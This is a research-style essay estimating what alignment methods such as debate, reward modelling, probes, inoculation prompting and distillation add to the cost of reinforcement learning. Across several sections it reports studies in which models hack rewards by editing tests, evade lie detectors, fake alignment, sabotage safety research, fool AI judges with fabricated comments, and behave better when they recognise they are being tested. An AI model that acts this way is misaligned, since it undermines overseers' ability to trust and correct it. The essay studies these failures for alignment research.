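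On this model, RL's share rises quickly from a low starting point and then levels off, and later growth in the budget goes to both stages. A constant handicap doesn't change the best division between them. If low utilization made each dollar of RL do only a seventh as much, for example, the curve would move down by the same amount everywhere. Ord's argument about information therefore doesn't by itself imply that companies should spend a small share on RL.

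The model is crude, and some of what it leaves out would raise RL's share. RL can teach skills that pretraining text hardly contains, such as working for hours with a set of software tools, and a company that sells those skills, such as Cursor, has good reason to devote more than 40% of training to RL. Good text is also running out, while developers can keep building new RL tasks, so they may be able to expand RL even when more pretraining would no longer be useful.

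Other evidence suggests that RL's share of training is unlikely to approach 100%. Before training Composer 2, Cursor's researchers gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by brief fine-tuning and identical RL runs. The copies that predicted code better before RL earned higher rewards after it. Better pretraining therefore seems to make RL more productive, which gives a company that spends heavily on RL a reason to pay for a better base model too.

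Developers also have some choice in how much RL a run uses. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (Bansal, 2026) compared 5 rollouts per question with 64. Training with 64 rollouts needed fewer questions to reach a given score, but training with 5 needed less compute early on, and both usually ended at about the same score. A developer with few good questions may therefore use far more compute on rollouts than one with plenty, and get a similar result.

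### Reinforcement learning before pretraining ends

Bansal's main experiment makes RL's share of training harder to define. Bansal and his colleagues pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies during pretraining, and applied RL to each copy instead of only to the finished model. For the copy saved after 4 billion tokens, RL raised the proportion of school mathematics problems it solved at the first attempt from about 2% to about 18%. From about 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did as well on this measure as the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and then RL.

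On harder, competition-level problems, RL alone improved every copy by 5–10 percentage points but never caught up with supervised fine-tuning. With the earliest copies, some runs improved a great deal and others not at all, depending on the random starting conditions, and the researchers reported the best of four runs. The experiment shows that RL can begin early in a small model, but it does not show that doing so saves money in a large one.

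Other researchers go further and apply RL to pretraining text itself, for instance by rewarding a model for reasoning that helps it predict what comes next. If developers adopt methods like these, they will report part of the cost of RL as pretraining. Cursor already does the opposite by counting next-token prediction from continued pretraining in the same 85% as RL. Two companies could then spend the same amount on rollouts but report very different shares for RL. Estimating how much an alignment method adds to the cost of training requires knowing how much of that training consists of generating and scoring rollouts, whichever stage the developer assigns it to.

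## What each proposal adds to the cost of a reinforcement learning run

Heavy spending on reinforcement learning (RL) brings back the cost differences between alignment methods only if the methods change how much the RL costs. If two developers each spend half of their training budget on RL, and neither one's alignment method makes the RL more expensive, their total costs are still equal.

The overhead multiplier, m, is how many times more an RL run costs with a given method than without it. If RL is a share r of the ordinary total, the method leaves 1 − r alone and raises the rest from r to rm. The new total, as a multiple of the old one, is

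(1 − r) + rm = 1 + r(m − 1)

The table gives an illustration for a method that triples the cost of RL. The 3 is an assumption, not a measurement.

| RL's share of the ordinary total | Total cost with m = 3 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.04 |
| 5% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 1.20 |
| 50% | 2.00 |

When RL was 2% of training costs, a method that tripled the cost of RL added only 4% to the total, but at 50% the same method doubles the total. The shared-base argument also gets weaker, because it assumed that method costs grow more slowly than pretraining costs. The cost of a method that multiplies RL spending is proportional to that spending, so if RL keeps its share as budgets grow, the method's cost grows as fast as the total.

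But two alignment methods with different multipliers can cost about the same if both multipliers are small. At r = 50%, methods with m = 1.1 and m = 1.2 have totals less than 5% apart, while m = 3 and m = 4 give totals of 2.0 and 2.5, a 25% difference. Comparing proposals therefore requires an estimate of m for each one.

### Reading is cheap and writing is expensive

Most proposals add models that read rollouts, write about them, or both. Under the earlier assumptions about utilization, writing a rollout accounts for 77% of its cost, and training on it for the other 23%. A second model of the same size that only reads the finished rollout adds about 8%, because reading takes a third of the arithmetic of training and runs at the same utilization. If the model also writes something as long as the rollout, it adds another 77%. The multipliers below all rest on these figures, which would change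 with different hardware or software.

Relaxed adversarial training needs an overseer to look at every sample. If an overseer as large as the main model reads each rollout and gives a score, m is about 1.08. If it writes a full-length analysis first, m is about 1.85. In Hubinger's version, the overseer is a person who uses the model to search for inputs that would make it misbehave. That search would take a lot of writing, so 1.85 is probably closer.

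A detector that looks inside the network uses far less compute. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers at one layer. For a network with 100 billion parameters and 10,000 such numbers per layer, this takes about 20,000 FLOP per token, a ten-millionth of the compute needed to generate the token. So m is practically 1, unless the model learns to evade the detector. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave trained models with lie detectors in 2025 and found that the models could become either honest or evasive, depending partly on the detector's accuracy. A developer who finds evasion has to improve the detector and run the RL again. If only one run in three gives an honest model, and the developer can tell an honest model from an evasive one, the expected multiplier is 3, however little compute the probe uses.

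Recursive reward modelling adds the cost of helping the evaluator. Suppose that for each rollout, assistants write three reports, each a fifth as long as the rollout, and the evaluator reads it all. That makes m about 1.5. But the developer doesn't need assisted evaluations of every rollout if a reward model can learn from a sample of them and score the rest accurately. If assistants help with 2% of rollouts and a full-sized reward model reads all of them, m falls to about 1.09.

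Amplification alongside RL trains a second model, M, in addition to the agent. M has to imitate the agent's finished rollouts, and it also has to write explanations of the agent for a person and learn from how well they work. If the explanations are as long as the rollouts, m is about 2. With imitation alone, m would be 1.23, because the developer would pay for training M but not for generating text with it.

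### Approval without waiting for the outcome

Approval-based training can have a cost multiplier, m, below 1. An overseer judges each step when the agent takes it, without waiting for the task's outcome. If the overseer reads everything once and writes verdicts a tenth as long as the steps, m is about 1.15. But if ordinary RL spends 30% of its money on a slow simulation that decides whether each attempt succeeded, and approval replaces that simulation at half the price, m is 0.85.

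MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is the best-known descendant of the idea. Researchers at Google DeepMind published it in 2025. The agent learns to maximise only the reward for its current step. That reward includes the overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later, but later events don't change it. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary RL taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, because easy tests raised its later reward. MONA removed that incentive, because the reward for writing the tests no longer depended on whether the program passed them.

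MONA takes about as much compute as ordinary RL with an AI judge. Its main drawback is lower performance, because the agent won't learn a good plan if the overseer can't see why it's good. An agent trained on outcomes could find that plan by trial and error.

### What it costs to train by debate

Of the proposals, debate has the most experimental evidence about training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained language models to argue about short stories. In the set-up, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge couldn't read the stories, which were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, but the debaters could show it verified quotations. As the debaters became more skilled, the judge's answers became more accurate. That didn't happen in consultancy, the comparison method, in which a single model argues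 for one answer with no opponent.

This was progress, because an earlier attempt to train debaters, in 2023, had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. But the experiment is weak evidence about the cost of full RL, because the researchers used a variant of direct preference optimization, a simpler method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. They also told the debaters which answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one, so the experiment tested whether debate helps a judge, not whether it teaches a model to give right answers.

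Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the second question at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The model plays both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who argues that the solution is wrong. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge and gives eight independent verdicts. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in favour of the solution, and Bob's is the remainder. The comparison method is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the same judge scores Alice's solution without hearing from Bob. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, because debate is meant for tasks where nobody has an answer key.

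Their design makes it possible to estimate m. For each problem, the software picks either Alice's turn or Bob's at random. It writes many alternative versions of that turn and carries each one through to a verdict. When it picks Alice's turn, the model has to write a critique of every solution. When it picks Bob's, the model writes many critiques of a single solution. So for each solution that the model trains on, it writes about two critiques and trains on one of them. If a critique costs as much as a solution, the cost before judging is

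1 + (2 × 0.77) + 0.23 ≈ 2.8

A critique could well cost that much even though the researchers limited Bob to 150 visible words, because the limit doesn't cover the hidden reasoning that Bob does first.

The judge also costs money. Early in the RLAIF runs, each of its visible responses was about 3,000 words long, and every solution needed eight of them. If a solution with its hidden reasoning is 10,000 words, and the judge costs a quarter as much per word as the main model, judging adds about half the cost of a rollout. Debate needs twice as many verdicts for each solution it trains on, so its full cost is about 3.8 times that of a rollout, compared with 1.5 times for RLAIF. This makes m about 2.5 relative to RLAIF and 3.8 relative to an automatic checker, which costs almost nothing.

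This still assumes that both methods need the same number of training solutions, but Kenton and colleagues report that debate took more steps to reach its best accuracy. They had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable. If that quadrupled the number of solutions needed, m would go from 2.5 to 10. But a lower learning rate doesn't always slow training in proportion, and they don't say how many more steps debate took. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also calls this kind of training expensive because each prompt leads to several turns among several models.

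At its peak, the model trained by debate solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for RLAIF and 77.3% for training with the answer key. Debate thus recovered about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and the answer key. Two percentage points is a small gain for a cost multiplier of 2.5 or more, and the researchers care more about how accuracy changed after the peak. It stayed near the peak with debate but fell with RLAIF, because the model was learning to fool the judge. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so one using RLAIF may keep paying for training that makes the model worse.

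This makes m harder to interpret, because the two methods differ in the model they produce as well as in cost. The result also comes from a single experiment on mathematics, with four debate runs, three RLAIF runs and one run with the answer key.

### How much debate a developer has to buy

Adding turns raises the cost quickly. If Alice may reply to Bob, and the software trains all three turns in the same way, the model writes six turns and trains on three for each first-turn solution it trains on. If every turn costs the same, the total is (6 × 0.77) + (3 × 0.23), or about 5.3, compared with 2.8 for a single critique. Real replies may be shorter, but the number of turns to write grows roughly with the square of the debate's length.

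Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from the reply when they used their normal judge. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the reply helped, and the model ended up nearly as accurate as with the normal judge and no reply. So a developer can pay for a better judge or for more debate, and on the figures above the better judge is much cheaper.

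*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reached a similar conclusion without any training. The study paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and measured how well each judge could tell right answers from wrong ones. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on this measure in three of the five pairings, and made no difference in the other two. Removing every turn after the first critique had no measurable effect.

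In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions in advance, which would keep a developer from paying for a critic that doesn't help. They present this rule as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. They also leave open whether later turns are worth more during training than in a finished model.

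The saving is larger if the critic doesn't need training. With a frozen critic, the model writes one solution and the critic writes one critique, so the cost is 1.77 plus 0.5 for judging. Compared with RLAIF, m falls from 2.5 to about 1.5. In preliminary runs, however, Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics did no better than RLAIF, and concluded that the critic has to learn along with the solver. But they also describe another group's work, which imitated training by picking the best of many outputs and found that improving the critic added little. Both results are preliminary, so nobody yet knows whether debate needs a trained critic.

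Ordinary debate can also fail to teach anything if a dishonest model hides an error in a claim that is too hard to refute. Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, is meant to prevent this. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover picks the claim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and the process repeats on that claim until it reaches one simple enough to check directly.

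Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models this way on questions about long texts. They updated the estimator after every round and the prover after every fifth round. The estimator's probabilities didn't improve reliably, and the prover barely changed during training. Training their largest model, which had 8 billion parameters, took four days for 120 rounds, or 48 minutes a round, even though they kept the debates short to save compute.

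Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what RL can learn, and say that scale isn't the whole problem. Their experiment can't really show that, because the prover hardly changed during training and so its incentives weren't tested. The models were also so weak that the smaller claims often had little to do with the larger one, and the answers from the model that checked the final claims were noisy. The result is still a useful warning about training cost. The theory requires only modest computation from the honest player, but it doesn't cover how many rollouts a model needs before it learns to play.

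### Which tasks pay the multiplier

Some methods apply to every rollout, and others only to tasks without an automatic check. If a method multiplies the cost of a fraction f of the RL by m, the total becomes 1 + rf(m − 1). The next table is based on r = 50% and the assumption that tasks without an automatic check make up a fifth of the RL.

| Method | Where it applies | Illustrative m | Total cost |
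|---|---|---|---|
| Internal detector that works first time | All tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Approval of each step | All tasks with several steps | 1.15 | Up to 1.08 |
| Relaxed adversarial training, overseer writes at length | All tasks | 1.85 | 1.43 |
| Amplification alongside RL | All tasks | 2 | 1.50 |
| Recursive reward modelling, every rollout assisted | Tasks without checkable answers | 1.5 | 1.05 |
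| Debate, frozen critic | Tasks without checkable answers | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Debate, trained critic | Tasks without checkable answers | 2.5 | 1.15 |

Debate has the largest multiplier here but adds less to the total than relaxed adversarial training does, because developers don't need a debate about answers they can check with a program. A method that looks for deception has to cover those answers too, since a model can be deceptive while solving equations correctly. This includes Hubinger's version of debate, and if a developer used that version for everything, the total would be at least 1.75.

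The one-fifth figure is a guess and may be too low. Patel and AJ report that one stage of RL for Alibaba's Qwen 3 covered more than 20 kinds of task. For some, a rule decided whether the answer was right. For others, an AI judge graded the answer, with or without a reference answer for comparison. They add that even programming isn't fully checkable, because training on tests teaches a model to pass tests, which is not quite the same as writing good code. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its program. The more often this happens, the more tasks need a judge as well as a checker.

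On tasks that need a judge, a careless developer also has to pay for one. Debate is therefore fairly compared with RLAIF or human feedback, so the table uses 2.5 rather than 3.8.

### The price of a judgement

So far, every judge has been a model. In 2020, people were expected to be the judges, and the main objection to debate and amplification was the human time they would need. The table below compares rough prices, assuming $50 an hour for people, 40 cents per million tokens for a small AI judge, and 5 cents an hour for an ordinary processor. These figures are illustrative, and specialists can cost several times more.

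| Kind of judgement | Assumed work | Cost per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Person writes a demonstration | 30 minutes | $25 |
| Person compares two answers or judges a debate | 5 minutes | $4.17 |
| AI judge gives eight verdicts | 32,000 tokens | 1.3 cents |
| Program checks the answer | 10 seconds | About 0.01 cents |
| Expert builds a task with its own checker | 20 hours, spread over 640 rollouts | $1.56 |

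At these prices, a million human verdicts cost $4.2 million, which is 14 times what DeepSeek says it spent on training R1. A million sets of AI verdicts cost about $13,000. If people had to judge every rollout, their pay would far exceed any of the computing overheads above.

Automatic checking, in the last row of the table, costs almost nothing to run, but making the tasks can be expensive. Patel and AJ note that another RL stage for Qwen 3 used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers. Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach, and finding such questions took a lot of filtering and many trial runs. They also report that AI companies hire people with doctorates to write questions and the marking guides, or rubrics, that AI judges use. If each of 4,000 questions cost $1,000, the set would cost $4 million, about as much as a million human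 verdicts, though it could be reused for later models.

Environments in which an agent uses software are harder still to build. According to Patel and AJ, these environments have to respond quickly, survive crashes, run many attempts at once, and stop the agent from breaking out or using up the machine's resources. They must also give a reward that the agent can't win by cheating. Most of this is engineering work that the developer pays for before the first rollout.

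The computer scientist Daniel Kang argued in 2025 that human data probably costs more than compute in training leading models. He relied partly on estimates of what data-labelling companies earn, and some of that money surely pays for data that never reaches a final training run. If he is roughly right, the multipliers matter less than the table of methods suggests. If a company spends as much on human data as on all its training compute, RL that takes 50% of the compute takes only 25% of the full budget, and a method with m = 3 multiplies that budget by 1.5 instead of 2. Careful and careless developers both buy most of this data to make their models more capable, so only the additional data that an alignment method needs counts as a cost of that method.

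Researchers' time is part of a method's cost, and it may get cheaper as well. Kenton and colleagues, for example, needed several rounds of adjustment before their debates worked. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with feedback from a weak one. The copies worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the experiments. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher and the best result the strong model could reach, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in seven days. But the copies' best method gave no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model, and some copies tried to cheat. On mathematics, one copy found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. People had to find and disqualify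 such entries.

### Whether AI judges removed the human bottleneck

Hubinger had suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, which would still have needed many examples from people. Kenton and colleagues removed that need by giving an existing model written instructions and letting it judge the entire run. This also avoids a problem Elasky and colleagues describe, where people's judgements usually arrive late and concern the outputs of an older version of the model.

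But a frozen judge has fixed weaknesses, and RL is very good at finding them. In the RLAIF runs, the model began adding fake comments from the judge or from Bob to its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training, and almost all did at 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's output shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and it checked less carefully.

Debate reduces this problem but has its own version of it. Without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew long and won almost every time, because length impressed the judge. The limit fixed that but kept Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. With the weakened judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution. Kenton and colleagues think debate training teaches the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. The 2025 survey warns of a worse case, in which debaters become so much more capable than the judge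 that training rewards sophisticated mistakes.

When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training problems, the model learned to fool the judge sooner. They suspect this is because a trick that fools the judge works on every problem, whereas each kind of problem takes different mathematics to solve. A developer who replaces human judges with AI judges may therefore have to spend part of the saving on more tasks.

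There is also evidence, from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), that AI judges benefit less from debate than people do. If this result holds more widely, a small AI judge lacks the ability to correct its judgments, which debate relies on. The paper proposes using several judges, an idea that researchers have hardly tested. A second judge of the same size would raise the cost of debate in the example above from 3.8 to 4.8, so the computing cost wouldn't rule it out.

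People still have to check whether the judge has gone wrong, but they only need to check a sample of its judgments. Measuring its accuracy to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 human checks, so doing this ten times during a run takes 24,000. If each check takes five minutes, that is 2,000 hours, or $100,000 at $50 an hour, which is small compared with the cost of a large RL run.

Checking costs much more when each task takes a long time to check. If an expert needs a full day per task, 24,000 checks take 192,000 hours and cost $9.6 million, even at the same low wage. The results also arrive too late to steer the training unless hundreds of experts work at once. If no expert can check the work unaided, as with a long research project by a model better than its supervisors, developers can't get a reliable sample at any price.

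## Adding alignment before, during or after reinforcement learning

An overhead multiplier matters only if the alignment method must run alongside reinforcement learning (RL). A developer could instead finish RL first and align the resulting model afterwards. That reasoning model would then be the shared starting point, as GPT-3 was for InstructGPT, and alignment methods would again differ only in a small last stage of training.

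If an ordinary RL run costs R, the total training costs with two alignment methods added after it are P + R + a₁ and P + R + a₂. With a base cost of 100, an RL cost of 100 and method costs of 2 and 6, the totals are 202 and 206, about 2% apart. Without the RL run, they would be about 4% apart. So if alignment can be added after RL, spending more on RL makes the relative gap between the methods smaller.

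A developer can also align the model before RL, or build alignment into the RL. The table assumes an alignment method that costs 2 as a separate stage and multiplies the cost of RL by 1.5 if it runs during RL. The last column assumes that one attempt in three produces an aligned model, and that the developer learns whether an attempt worked only when training ends.

| When the developer adds alignment | Formula | Cost of one attempt | Expected cost of success |
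|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | P + a + R | 202 | 406 |
| During RL | P + mR | 250 | 550 |
| After RL | P + R + a | 202 | 206 |

If alignment comes after RL and fails, the developer goes back to the finished reasoning model and repeats the alignment stage, which costs 2. If it fails when done before or during RL, the developer has to return to the base model and pay for the RL again.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the company spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model, which uses 42 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. At $2 per GPU-hour and 25% utilization, that pretraining would have cost about $17 million. Running the RL three times instead of once would add about 27% to the total cost, while running a $50,000 alignment stage three times would add less than 1%.

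### What reinforcement learning can teach by accident

Aligning last works only if a small stage can correct whatever RL has taught the model. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that RL can teach more than the developer intended. They made sure that models knew about loopholes in coding environments from Anthropic's production RL, and trained them on those environments. The models learned reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task. They also became worse in ways that nobody had rewarded. They pretended to be aligned, reasoned about harmful goals and, in one test, tried to sabotage safety research 12% of the time.

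*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect in an open 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers made the tests for 103 programming problems wrong, so that honest solutions would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. Within 24 training steps, most runs had learned to cheat on nearly every problem. These runs also showed more misalignment on a set of tests, such as whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

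### Aligning the finished model

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to repair a misaligned model with ordinary RLHF. The model then behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found something similar without RL. They fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code, which made it misaligned in general, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards it almost never gave misaligned answers to standard test questions. When the prompt asked for an answer in a format that resembled the insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time, about ten times as often as on the standard questions. That is still a large improvement, and a company might accept it in a chatbot. But an agent that went wrong at that rate would do so 4,000 times in a million tasks, and the standard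 test would not reveal the problem.

The best evidence for a last stage that needs little compute comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which AI agents looked for the training methods. The paper covers ten alignment failures that already had tests, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score and tried again. The copies couldn't use answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

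The best method for each failure beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and it also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents cost at most $960 per failure, and about 150 half-hour training runs at $3 an hour added about $225. The whole search cost roughly $1,200 per failure, excluding evaluations.

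In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

These results are weaker than the title suggests. On flattery, two single runs with the full set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. The check that a method hadn't damaged the model's abilities could miss a drop of up to about 11 points, and instruction-following fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. Each failure already had a test, and Chen and colleagues warn that an automated researcher has no such test to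 work with when a failure is new or rare, as hidden misalignment from RL would probably be.

A model can also look better than it is if it recognizes that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or failing a test on purpose. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the model often recognized the tests and misbehaved less when it did, so the real improvement may be smaller.

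The effects of a late alignment stage may not last either, because developers keep training their models. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) lists whether alignment from supervised fine-tuning survives later capability RL as an important open question. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements would survive extensive RL on other tasks. If alignment wears off with every update, the developer can repeat it, and four repeats of a stage that costs 2 add only 8 to a total of 202. Repetition is a more serious problem if it reduces the model's abilities each time. *ThinkSafe* (2026) calls this problem a "safety tax" in reasoning models, where training for reasoning can weaken earlier safety training and restoring safety can weaken reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that supervised safety training can damage reasoning in this way and that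 safety training by RL did better. Using RL instead would turn the cheap last stage into another RL run, though probably a short one.

### Aligning the model before reinforcement learning

Early alignment also takes little compute if it works. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the motives they should have, before any fine-tuning. Their main experiment used 190 million tokens, or 0.002% of a 10-trillion-token pretraining run.

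Baines and colleagues trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on documents about a charter of fair rules for choosing ships for trading voyages. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. If just 164 of the examples favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter in only 13% of conflicts. In conversation, its answers still described the charter correctly and expressed a preference for it.

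Baines and colleagues also replaced supervised fine-tuning with RL, using a different model. The early documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after RL without written reasoning. The researchers cite other work in which some effects of early training lasted through RL, so early alignment isn't useless. But a company's RL tasks will often reward something that conflicts slightly with its principles, and in this experiment a small conflict was enough to weaken the effect of the early documents.

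Jose and Stastny tried early training against the problem that Anthropic had found. They trained their model on about 200 million tokens of documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find loopholes. They hoped the model could then learn to cheat on tests without concluding that it was a bad character. The model adopted this view in conversation and defended it in debates. However, it learned to cheat faster than models that learned without the documents, and its misalignment scores after RL were higher (0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36).

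A safe starting point can still influence what RL does, because RL can only reinforce behaviour that the model already produces. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models on simulated users, half of whom rewarded bad advice. Larger models exploited these users less when acting as a life coach, but more when acting as a general assistant. Most standard safety tests run before RL didn't predict which models would go wrong. A developer who aligns early may therefore have to run the RL to find out whether the model stays aligned, which is why this order is so expensive in the table.

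### Cheap changes during reinforcement learning

The remedy that worked best for MacDiarmid and colleagues was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model in the prompt during RL that reward hacking is acceptable in this task. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer means disobeying, so the habit is less likely to spread into general misbehaviour. In Jose and Stastny's replication, models trained with such a prompt were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat.

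This adds almost no compute. The average rollout in *MiMo-V2.6* is at least 110,000 tokens long, so an extra 20-token sentence would lengthen it by less than 0.02%. Alignment during RL can therefore have a multiplier of practically 1. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used the technique in production.

Inoculation prompting isn't reliable yet. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt can itself come to trigger misaligned answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately false answers with an inoculation prompt, then gave it the same prompt with unrelated questions. It gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with 22% when the false answers came from another model. Anthropic has also found that longer training sometimes weakens the effect, and that it can be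 hard to predict which prompts will work.

The model also still cheats, so a developer who wants working code has to close the loopholes or grade more carefully. Xiaomi spent 12.7% of its RL budget on grading, or about $330,000, partly on AI graders that compare solutions which all pass the tests. Doubling that would add less than 2% to the estimated cost of pretraining and RL together. A careless developer has reason to pay for much of this too, since better grading also makes a more useful model. (Generating rollouts took only 44% of Xiaomi's RL budget, so methods that mainly add writing would have lower multipliers there than under the earlier assumption of 77%.)

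### Copying what reinforcement learning taught

Distillation, in which a student model imitates a teacher, could give developers another way to separate ability from alignment. In its simplest form, the student trains on answers the teacher wrote, as in supervised fine-tuning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. A rollout of 10,000 tokens then gets 10,000 scores instead of one, so the student learns much more from each attempt.

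Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives two measured comparisons.

| Experiment | RL | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 developers, small model on a mathematics test | 17,920 GPU-hours, score 67.6% | 1,800 GPU-hours, score 74.4% |
| Thinking Machines Lab, copying an RL-trained model into its own base | 70 steps | Under 10 steps, 50–100 times less compute |

Neither saving includes the cost of training the teacher with RL, which has to happen once before anyone can copy the result. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the difference to RL using most of its compute to search for good strategies, while a student only has to learn the strategy that the search found. The second experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model and only mathematics, and the lab sells a service for this kind of training, so the saving may be smaller for a large agent. But even the tenfold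 saving would let a developer copy an RL run for a tenth of its cost.

In Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, the non-profit proposes using copies to remove misalignment:

1. The developer trains a strong model with whatever RL works best, even if it learns to cheat.
2. The developer fine-tunes this model to stop cheating on a chosen set of tasks and collects its work on them.
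3. AI systems and people remove any examples in which it still cheats.
4. The original base model trains on what is left.

The copy should gain the abilities without ever being rewarded for cheating. Redwood Research expects this to cost very little compared with the RL, especially when the student is the teacher's own base model, but offers no measurements. The developer can't simply do the same filtering in the original run, because the model may still learn something useful from a rollout that includes some cheating, and RL would also train the model to get past the filter.

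However, the measured savings may not apply to this plan. Redwood's student learns from finished examples that the developer has selected, but the 50–100-fold saving comes from having the teacher score whatever the student writes. Thinking Machines Lab estimated that raising an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70% on a mathematics test by imitating finished examples would take about 2 million prompts and cost roughly as much as RL. Imitation may be cheaper when the student is the base model the teacher was trained from. Otherwise, a developer who wants the larger saving has to let a possibly misaligned teacher score every token, and the student gets the best score by behaving exactly like the teacher.

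On-policy distillation could also repair alignment after other training. Thinking Machines Lab trained an assistant model on company documents mixed with chat data, which lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. It then used the original model as the teacher, which raised the score to 83% without erasing what the assistant had learned from the documents. A developer might restore alignment after RL in the same way, using the aligned pre-RL model as the teacher. But following instructions is easy to test, and the method may not work as well on hidden motives.

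### When faults come along with the copy

Training examples can pass on a model's faults even after careful filtering. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved cats, for example, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers, but a student model trained on the remaining answers sometimes favored cats too. They called this subliminal learning.

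Subliminal learning is a particular problem for distilling RL back into the same base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits pass most consistently when the teacher and student come from the same model, which is also the case where Redwood expects copying to be cheapest. Using a different base may not solve the problem. The same paper cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects, as they must to copy general ability. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student may also pick up related traits that the teacher was never given.

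Subliminal learning may be easier to avoid than it first seemed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) traced it to LoRA, a common way of saving compute that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's own unchanged. In one experiment, a student named wolves as its favourite animal 9% of the time before training. After training with a medium-sized set of added parameters, it did so 50% of the time, but with the largest set it did so only 10% of the time. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters, and it usually faded when the test prompt differed from the one used in training.

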